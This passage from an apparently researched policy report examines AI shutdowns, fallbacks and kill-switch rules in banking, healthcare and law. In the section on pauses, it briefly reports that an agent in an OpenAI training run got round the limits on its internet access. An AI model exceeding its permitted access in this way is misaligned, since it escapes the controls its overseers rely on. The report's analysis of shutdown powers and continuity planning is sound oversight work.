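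Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about before the models went offline. Perez thinks current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the staged return, which requires evidence at each stage.

### Who lost work

No published account seems to name a bank, hospital or law firm that had to interrupt services because Fable or Mythos was unavailable. The clearest case in the legal sector is a supplier, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes the company's claim that it "lost the latest tool at the center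 of its development instantaneously".

Legion called the harm "existential", but a company asking a court for urgent relief has an incentive to describe its losses that way. Legion had also operated without Fable until 9 June. It dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes, so no court tested the claimed losses or the order.

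The withdrawal also interrupted safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The evidence on banks is unclear. JPMorgan Chase was among the first organisations to use an earlier preview of Mythos for defence. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* states both that such firms lost the model overnight and that selected US partners kept the preview version. Indian technology executives told NDTV that companies had suffered an "operational shock", but named none. An executive quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* thought that hospitals and banks "could" be affected. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee imagines a bank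 customer whose AI assistant stops while checking a suspicious transaction.

Most law firms had not started using Fable. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk* predicted little immediate disruption because most legal software ran on older models. Harvey, a large supplier of legal AI, offered Fable only to customers who asked for it. Anthropic could keep users' prompts for 30 days, and Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 launch* predicted that this would rule out Fable for client work.

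The small effect is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that banks had used for two years. In *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, Viswanathan and Wadehra list some of the functions that Indian banks and lenders could lose, including credit decisions, identity checks, fraud detection and replies to complaints. They write that most of these institutions reach US models over the internet, through software built on those models.

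### Pauses that spare existing customers

Users lose less if a system is stopped before they depend on it. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request and released it in July. Customers had to wait for the new model but could keep using what they had.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 seems to have had a similar effect. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and "inference with tool-use", which means running a model that can operate software. The press treated the announcement as a pause in training, and no report seems to describe customers losing a model they already used, although the wording could literally include customers' own agents. Customers did lose a model they were expecting,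 because OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Switching to an older model

A customer who lost Fable could switch to Opus 4.8 by choosing it from a menu or changing a setting in a program, but getting the same quality of work could take much longer. People adjust their instructions to suit one model, and another model may interpret them differently, format its answers in a way the next program can't process, or refuse requests the first one accepted.

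A substitute can also find problems just as well but overwhelm the staff who review the actions it stops. The detector in the earlier example made 1,089 stops in 100,000 actions. A substitute that caught as many harmful actions but wrongly flagged twice as many harmless ones would make 2,088, or about 21 an hour over 100 working hours. A reviewer who can finish 12 an hour would fall further behind every hour.

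An institution can find this out in advance by running both models on, say, 1,000 past cases with known outcomes and reviewing the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 50, a reviewer who needs five minutes for each could read them all in about four hours. The institution would need to repeat the test whenever either model changed. It should also run some live work through the substitute from time to time to catch problems the test would miss, such as an expired account.

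Burnside, a lawyer, advises companies to list the work that relies on a particular model and confirm that a comparable alternative exists. Opus 4.8 could replace Fable in June only because the order covered two models rather than everything Anthropic makes. A broader US order could affect two US suppliers at once.

Some people therefore want institutions to run AI on their own computers. Viswanathan and Wadehra think Indian banks can't feasibly do this, because the hardware costs too much and the bank only licenses the model. Their objection is strongest for the most capable models. A smaller model that anyone may download could probably sort complaints or extract dates from letters on a bank's own machines, which would keep the simplest work going.

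Since Fable's return, Opus 4.8 has automatically answered any request that the classifier blocks, and the user receives a notice. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) drew bankers' attention to this fallback. It is better than an error message, but part of a long programming task may now run on a model the customer did not choose. A bank that approves Fable for such work should also test Opus 4.8 on it.

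### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software monitors millions of Windows computers for intruders. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a routine update to the software's detection rules. One rule required 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to use the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The software loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

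This was an accident, but Windows halts on errors of this kind partly to avoid damaging data, so each computer worked as designed. In the terms from the start of this report, the computers were fail-halt, but that did not make a hospital full of them fail-safe.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many of those that had crashed could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. Six days later, CrowdStrike said about 97% of the affected software was working again.

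Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled all non-urgent operations and appointments that Friday but kept its emergency departments open. In England, many family doctors lost access to the system that holds their patients' records and appointments. Parametrix, an insurer that covers computer outages, estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion, including about $1.9 billion in healthcare and $1.15 billion in banking.

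In a July 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Jeffrey Tully, Christian Dameff and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to measure what hospitals had lost. They had already been scanning US hospitals' internet-connected systems regularly to detect the effects of cyberattacks, and they compared which services responded before, during and after the faulty update.

The researchers could observe 2,232 hospitals, of which 759 (34%) lost at least one service. They counted 1,098 failed services and identified 239 that patients' care relied on directly, such as access to records and scans or the monitoring of unborn babies. They could not determine the purpose of more than half of the failed services. Most services came back within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days.

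The scan could detect only services visible from the internet. A hospital whose drug cabinets or bedside computers failed while its website kept working would have counted as unaffected. The count could also be too high, because the researchers did not confirm with the hospitals that CrowdStrike's update was to blame, and Microsoft's cloud service had a separate outage at about the same time. CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" for these reasons. The researchers measured services, not patients, so the study can't show whether anybody came to harm.

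After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending such updates to a small group of computers first and let customers choose when to receive them. A hospital that waits a day gives other customers time to find any fault, but goes that day without protection against the newest attacks.

### How long a hospital can work on paper

Hospitals plan for computer failures with what they call downtime procedures. Details vary, but a ward typically works like this:

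1. Staff open a recent copy of the patient records on a computer set aside for the purpose, and print the medication charts.
2. Doctors write their orders on prepared forms.
3. Someone carries the forms to the pharmacy and laboratory, and the laboratory telephones urgent results to the ward.
4. When the computers return, staff type in what happened and check that the record matches the drugs each patient received.

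The computer in the first step is no help if it runs the same security software and crashes with the others. Printing the charts once a day would give the ward something to work from, although the newest orders would be missing. Paper also has no automatic checks. A doctor who orders warfarin and the antibiotic from the Philadelphia trial on paper gets no alert, so the pharmacist has to notice the combination.

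US government guidance suggests that a ward keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours. That would have covered most of the service failures in the San Diego study. Outages caused by cyberattacks last much longer. The University of Vermont's main hospital went without its electronic records for about four weeks in 2020, and Ascension, a chain of about 140 hospitals, took more than a month to restore its records everywhere in 2024. In 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, advised them to prepare for four weeks or more without essential systems.

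Staff also have to type paper records into the system once it is running again. Suppose a ward makes 30 entries an hour and each takes two minutes to type. Every hour of downtime then adds an hour of typing. One clerk can enter the records from an eight-hour outage in a day, but a four-week outage would leave 672 hours of typing. Until someone finishes it, doctors have to look for a patient's history in two places.

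Staff may be unable to follow a downtime procedure even when their hospital has one. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 reports of safety problems during computer downtime at US hospitals. In 46% of them, the hospital had no procedure or staff had not followed it. About half of the reports involved laboratory tests. Staff report problems more often than days that go well, so these figures do not show how often downtime procedures fail. They do suggest that hospitals should practise sending laboratory samples and results by hand.

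Delayed test results can contribute to deaths. In June 2024 a cyberattack disabled Synnovis, which runs laboratories for several London hospitals. King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

### Whether staff can still do the work

Handing work back to staff is possible only if there are enough of them. Suppose a bank's AI assistant answers 3,000 customers a day and a person would need six minutes for each. Replacing it would take 300 hours of work a day, or 40 people working seven and a half hours each. If the bank has kept only ten, three-quarters of the customers will get no answer, so the bank needs to decide beforehand which requests come first, such as reports of stolen cards.

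The plan also depends on staff being as good at the work as they were before they had the AI. A study of colonoscopy in Poland casts some doubt on this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and an AI system can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

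Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. It covered four clinics and 19 experienced doctors. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it in only some examinations, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

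| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 than before. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between about 2 and 10. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on the AI's markings become less attentive when they search without them.

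The study was observational, so other changes could explain the fall. The clinics went from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Most randomised trials have found that AI raises the detection rate while it is switched on, but the last row of the table shows that doctors with AI in this study found fewer adenomas than they had without it a few months earlier. This suggests that something besides loss of skill had changed.

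The doctors had also kept in practice, since they still did 47% of their examinations without AI. If three months of part-time use weakened their skills, occasional practice sessions would not be enough to protect them. If workload was the cause, the remedy would be fewer appointments. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and later test both groups without it.

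Even if the loss of skill is real, it need not be a reason to give up the AI. Suppose the AI raises the detection rate from 28% to 34% while it works, and the rate falls to 22% when the AI fails. If the AI is available 99% of the time, the average is still almost 34%. The loss matters during an outage, when a clinic that examines 50 people would find adenomas in 11 of them instead of 14. Most colonoscopies can wait, so the clinic could postpone routine ones until the AI is back and have its best doctors do the urgent ones.

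Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. The test was small, but it suggests that staff who practise for an outage should rehearse decisions as well as manual tasks. For instance, a fraud team could spend an hour deciding real cases without the model's score, then compare its answers with the known outcomes.

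### Patch or disconnect

In October 2026 many organisations had to consider switching off systems that were still working. PHP is a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and researchers using AI had helped to find flaws in it that could let attackers steal data or disrupt sites. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that organisations rushed to fix the flaws on 21 October, and that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could.

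The advice left the decision to whoever ran each system and required the fix to be in place before restarting. In the June order, the government had made the decision for everyone and initially set no such condition.

Those affected included banks, airlines, telephone companies, government services, Wikipedia and parts of the BBC. Published reports do not distinguish the services that organisations switched off on purpose from those that failed during the repair. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes the outages from this work as limited.

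Some systems did not restart properly. The following month, an internal NSA network for classified information went offline. The NSA said this happened during routine maintenance, but the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP repairs. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays in the same week, but the bank attributed them to a separate software bug, so they do not count as harm from the PHP response.

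An institution can compare the two risks with the same kind of rule it would use for an approval gate. Suppose that taking a bank's website offline costs £40,000 an hour during the day and a break-in would cost £20 million. Disconnecting is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.2% an hour. At three in the morning, when an hour offline might cost £4,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%. If the chance is between those two figures, the bank could reasonably stay online until the evening and then disconnect.

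If a fix is available, the bank still has to decide whether to test it first. Suppose, for illustration, that testing takes six hours, that one untested fix in 50 causes an outage costing £5 million, and that a break-in would cost £20 million. Skipping the test has an expected cost of £100,000. If the chance of a break-in is 0.2% an hour, waiting six hours has an expected cost of about £240,000, so the bank should install the fix at once. If the chance is 0.05% an hour, the expected cost of waiting is about £60,000, and the bank should test first. CrowdStrike's customers could not make this choice in 2024, because the update installed automatically.

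Banks will probably have to decide whether to take systems offline more often as AI finds more flaws. In May 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that large US banks were fixing flaws in days instead of weeks and might have to take systems offline more often. A month later, the head of Japan's banking lobby warned that AI-enabled attacks might force banks there to suspend cash machines and online banking, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). A bank that plans a shutdown can at least choose a quiet hour, warn customers to withdraw cash and keep its phone lines staffed.

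## Rules that require both an off switch and a fallback

A bank that takes a system offline still has to keep processing payments. A few AI laws require a way to stop a system, and resilience rules require firms to keep services running when something fails. In June 2026, India's central bank proposed guidance that asked lenders for both.

### The Indian draft

The Reserve Bank of India first issued its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) as a draft. The draft covered every model a lender uses, whether built in-house or bought, and defined "model" broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that sets loan rates. The Reserve Bank announced it on 24 June in a press release, *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026), and gave the public a month to comment.

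Several paragraphs of the draft bear on stopping:

- Paragraph 43 asks lenders to plan for a model becoming unavailable, performing worse or failing, and to arrange a fallback, such as staff, a substitute or a backup.
- Paragraph 60 asks for ways to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model, "including kill-switch arrangements".
- Paragraph 61 asks lenders to allow for automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine), over-reliance on models and decision fatigue.
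- Paragraph 63 asks them to review overrides, incidents and near misses, and to improve their oversight accordingly.

The draft covers the fallback and the kill switch in different chapters and does not connect them. It also leaves each lender to decide who may use the switch, how quickly the fallback must take over and how long it must last.

### A bank switches off its fraud model

The figures in this example are invented. An Indian bank screens 600,000 payments a day, of which 300 are fraudulent. Its fraud model, which comes from an outside supplier, normally catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments. Thirty reviewers check the alerts at four minutes each, which takes 216 of their combined 225 working hours a day.

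At eight one morning, the supplier installs an update that makes the model flag 10% of legitimate payments. The bank has two sets of fixed rules in reserve. The wide rules catch 50% of frauds and flag 1% of legitimate payments, while the narrow rules catch 35% and flag 0.5%.

| What the bank does | Frauds missed a day | Honest payments held a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the model as normal | 60 | 3,000 | 216 |
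| Leaves the faulty model on | 60 | 60,000 | 4,000 |
| Switches it off with no fallback | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to the wide rules | 150 | 6,000 | 410 |
| Switches to the narrow rules | 195 | 3,000 | 207 |

Leaving the faulty model on would require more than 500 reviewers, so the bank has to switch it off. Without a fallback, 240 more frauds than usual would succeed each day, costing ₹4.8 million at ₹20,000 each. The narrow rules reduce that extra loss to ₹2.7 million, and the existing team can handle the alerts.

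The wide rules would stop another 45 frauds a day, worth ₹900,000, but the bank would have to borrow about 25 trained reviewers and would hold 3,000 more honest payments. Even if the extra staff cost nothing, the wide rules are worthwhile only if a mistaken hold does less than ₹300 of harm on average.

By ten o'clock the faulty model has also stopped about 5,000 payments, around 20 of them fraudulent. The bank could release them all quickly, but checking them would take more than 330 hours. It could instead run them through the wide rules, which would leave about 60 to check by hand in four hours. Those 60 would include perhaps half of the frauds.

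Decision fatigue is a particular risk at this point. The reviewers have spent two hours on alerts of which only 1 in 250 was a fraud, so they may have started to approve everything. The bank could give the fallback's first alerts to colleagues who did not work on the faulty ones.

The draft requires a lender to validate a model independently before using it, which makes it hard to choose a substitute during an emergency. A lender that wants a second model as its fallback should therefore validate it and obtain any approval it needs in advance.

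Restarting could take longer than stopping. If the supplier's correction is a material change, the bank has to validate and approve the model again. The draft assigned approval of high-risk models to a board committee. If the process takes five days, the narrow rules let through 675 more frauds than the model would have, costing ₹13.5 million. Going back to the supplier's previous version might be faster, if the bank's contract allows it and the bank has tested that version with its current systems.

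Under the draft, lenders should also tell everyone affected when they retire a model, but that provision does not clearly cover a temporary shutdown. During one, the bank's call centre would need to know within minutes that the rules for holding payments had changed.

### What changed in the final guidance

The Reserve Bank issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the guidance kept human oversight and kill switches but set no uniform standard for either. It also set no deadline, so each lender decides when to apply the principles.

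Two of the changes would help the bank in the example. In exceptional circumstances, lenders may now use a model before validating it, with suitable controls and approvals. The final definition of a model also excludes fixed rules that involve no statistical or similar technique. The bank could therefore keep its reserve rules ready without treating them as a model, although it would still have to manage their risks if they mattered to its business.

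*RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports that a senior management committee will approve high-risk models. Managers can usually meet sooner than a board committee, which would shorten the wait for a restart. *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the board's risk committee will approve these models, as in the draft. Kumari's account is more likely to be right because it describes how the final text differs from the draft.

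The final guidance also calls for human oversight and output checks when an AI model can use tools or carry out actions, according to Kumari. News reports on the final text mention kill switches but not fallbacks, so it is unclear whether the guidance still includes paragraph 43.

### What the 72% figure counts

There is little evidence on whether banks can switch off their models. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and advice to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026 and asked which area of AI-related risk their bank was least prepared for. Of the respondents, 34% chose kill-switch procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators.

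American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* added the two figures together for its headline. But a bank's least prepared area may still be adequate, and a banker who chose another area may work for a bank with no kill switch. The survey also counted people rather than banks. It therefore doesn't show what share of banks lack a kill switch, which could be more or less than 34%.

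In an interview for the article, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US agency that insures bank deposits, warned that cutting off fraud screening without a fallback is "its own operational incident". He recommended first slowing the system, then restricting it, then requiring people to approve its actions, and stopping it completely only as a last resort. This order suits a model whose errors grow slowly. But in the example, adding human approval would have made matters worse because the reviewers already had far too many alerts.

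Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a kill switch untested in live operation "isn't a control". A bank could test one by running its fallback for an hour on a quiet Sunday and counting the alerts it produces. US banks have had less guidance on this than Indian banks because a federal regulator's revised guidance on models, issued in April 2026, left out generative AI and AI agents. The regulator excluded them because they were changing so quickly.

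### Europe's stop button and its continuity rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to have a stop button or similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. The developer must build and explain this control, and the organisation using the system must assign people who can use it. That organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

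Article 15, which deals with errors and faults, allows developers to make a system robust through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The backup is therefore optional, while the stop is compulsory. A backup under Article 15 also protects the AI system, not necessarily the service. A bank could have two copies of a credit model and still have nobody who can assess a loan when both are off.

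These duties have not yet taken effect. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The list expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so even after 2027 the Act would not require a stop button on the fraud model in the example.

European banks already have continuity duties under another law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA covers a bank's computer systems, including AI. The bank must have continuity plans and test them at least once a year. It also needs an exit strategy for outside services that support its important functions, so that it can leave a supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service to customers.

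DORA also lets financial supervisors, as a last resort, order a bank to suspend its use of a service if a supplier that the EU has designated as critical fails to deal with a serious risk. The suspension lasts until the supplier has dealt with the risk. Supervisors must first consider whether the suspension would endanger the bank's own operations, and they must give the bank time to carry out its exit plan. Customers had no such time when a US order took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

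This power applies only to designated suppliers. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many banks reach AI models through those clouds, but a bank that buys directly from a smaller AI company has to rely on its own contract and exit plan.

### Britain's limits on disruption

British regulators require banks, insurers and other large financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, such as making payments. This is the most disruption the firm could allow before the harm to customers or markets became intolerable, and it must include a time limit. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible situations.

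Staff can use a time limit to work out when to stop repairs and switch to the fallback. If a bank can tolerate 24 hours without payments and its fallback takes four hours to start, it has to decide by the twentieth hour. This applies whether or not AI caused the failure.

However, time alone can be a poor measure of a failed safeguard. If the bank in the example switched off its fraud model and let every payment through, it would meet any time limit on payments while 240 more frauds a day succeeded. The rules allow firms to add other measures, so the bank could also limit how many payments it processes without screening.

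Each firm sets these limits for itself, but one fault may affect many firms at once. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in June 2026 that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before. She asked whether important firms need a completely separate system to switch to, or the ability to rebuild their core systems quickly from nothing. She also raised the possibility of one bank taking over another's basic functions, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022.

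A separate system would protect a bank from faults like the CrowdStrike update only if it ran different software from the main system. This is expensive because the bank has to maintain, test and train staff on two systems. Taking over another bank's customers requires spare capacity. If four equal banks each ran at 80% of capacity and one failed, the other three would have to run at about 107%. They could cover payments and cash withdrawals but probably not everything else.

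### When nobody can approve every action

In the same speech, Breeden said that relying on a person to be involved in every action an AI agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic." Suppose a million customers of one bank each have an agent that makes five payments a day. If bank staff spent ten seconds on each payment, they would need almost 14,000 hours a day, the work of more than 1,800 people. Customers could approve their own payments in under a minute a day, but many would soon approve them without reading them.

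She was not proposing to remove people from control. For payments, she identified three questions for regulators and industry: how to settle disputes and assign liability for mistaken or fraudulent transactions, how to keep payments from splitting into closed systems as each firm develops its own protocols for agents, and how customers can safely authorise an agent to make many transactions. A customer might allow an agent to spend £100 a week on groceries at two named shops. Nobody would have to approve each order, and if the agent bought the wrong food, the customer could lose at most £100 a week.

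The market-wide trading controls that Breeden raised would help if agents all reacted to an event in the same way. The Bank of England is also experimenting with simulations to find which features of an agent's design cause this herding. Regulators could then try to prevent herding at the design stage, which would do less harm than halting a market after prices had fallen.

These proposals limit the damage from an agent's mistakes without requiring anyone to catch each one. They suit losses that someone can refund. A refund can't undo the harm from taking the wrong drug, so limits on total spending or volume have no close equivalent in prescribing.

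### When a medical device is withdrawn

Health regulators mostly treat the withdrawal of a device as something hospitals need to know about in advance. Since January 2025, EU law has required a manufacturer to give notice if it expects to interrupt or end the supply of a device and this could foreseeably cause serious harm. It must tell the authorities, and the hospitals or distributors it supplies, at least six months ahead unless the circumstances are exceptional.

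US law deals more directly with the harm that removing a device can cause. The Food and Drug Administration can order a company to recall a device that could kill or seriously injure patients. But the order cannot require hospitals to give up the device if the agency finds that removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. Few rules on stopping AI require this comparison.

The EU's notice duty falls on the device manufacturer, which leaves a gap when the device depends on another company's AI model. If that company withdraws the model overnight, the manufacturer may find out only when the hospital does. The manufacturer can reduce this risk through its contract with the supplier, or by keeping a copy of the model that it can run itself.

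Giving notice also does not provide a fallback. Suppose a hospital uses AI to move scans of suspected strokes to the front of the radiologist's queue. When the AI is off, the scans go back to order of arrival. If 12 scans are waiting and each takes 10 minutes, a stroke patient who would have been next now waits two hours. The emergency department could call to have the scan moved forward, but only if staff know that the software has stopped.

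### Seven binding laws out of forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written to govern AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven.

| Law | Who can stop what |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The organisation using a high-risk system can stop it, and authorities can take systems and models off the market |
| South Korea's informatisation law | Any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent physical harm |
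| South Korea's 2026 AI law | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties |
| Vietnam's 2025 AI law | Developers and providers must act after a serious incident, and state agencies can order a suspension or recall |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Regulators can suspend a service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and regulators can order a stop |
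| California's AI Transparency Act | A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The EU Act leaves this to private organisations and does not allow any public authority to order a stop.

Perez found that none of the seven fully covers how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may restart. Some cover part of this. China's 2026 rules require a provider to keep the records when it stops a service because of a major threat, and to notify users before a service ends. Vietnam gives existing systems in healthcare and finance 18 months to comply instead of the usual 12, though its authorities can suspend a dangerous system before then.

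The survey leaves out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. It therefore excludes DORA, Britain's disruption limits, medical device law and the kill-switch rules for trading firms. A European bank has more duties to shut systems down and keep services running than the count of seven suggests, but they are spread across several laws.

In his study of reported incidents, Perez also looked at what was missing when nobody stopped a harmful system. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible but not in place. In 506 of these, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use, and in the other 126 the technology was missing. But for AI agents, which in his study include driverless cars and robots, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 incidents.

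The figure of 506 depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes and similar content. He counted them as legal gaps, although he recognised that nobody can reliably screen them in advance. The figures for agents come from a small sample, but they suggest that new legal powers will achieve little unless somebody also builds the controls.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress on 23 July 2026, with Nathaniel Moran as its only cosponsor. According to Perez, the bill would apply to developers above set levels of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop running a model, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a type of incident defined in the bill.

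The June withdrawal is a good argument for such a law. The government had no power designed for stopping an AI model, so it used export controls, which restricted access based on users' nationality rather than what they were doing. A power to suspend one pattern of use might have blocked the suspected misuse while letting other customers keep using the model.

The difference could be large. Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an attack costing $10 billion, which makes the expected loss $100 million. Shutting down the model would prevent the attack but cost its users $200 million, so it would do more harm than good. Suspending one pattern of use might prevent 80% of the expected loss and cost users only $2 million. (These figures are illustrative.)

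One objection to emergency powers to order an AI shutdown is that an official could use them wrongly or too readily, since the government would be blamed for an attack while banks and hospitals would bear the losses from a needless shutdown. A control that can stop a widely used model is also a target for attackers, and a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Perez favours these powers, despite the difficulty of stopping agents that run across several companies.

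The objection about needless shutdowns would be weaker if the law required the government to consider the harm a shutdown could cause. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Only developers would have to maintain the capabilities in the federal bill, so a hospital or bank would still have to arrange its own fallback.

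Perez noted in early October 2026 that the bill had gone to a House subcommittee and had not become law. Several AI safety campaign groups, including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, support it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.
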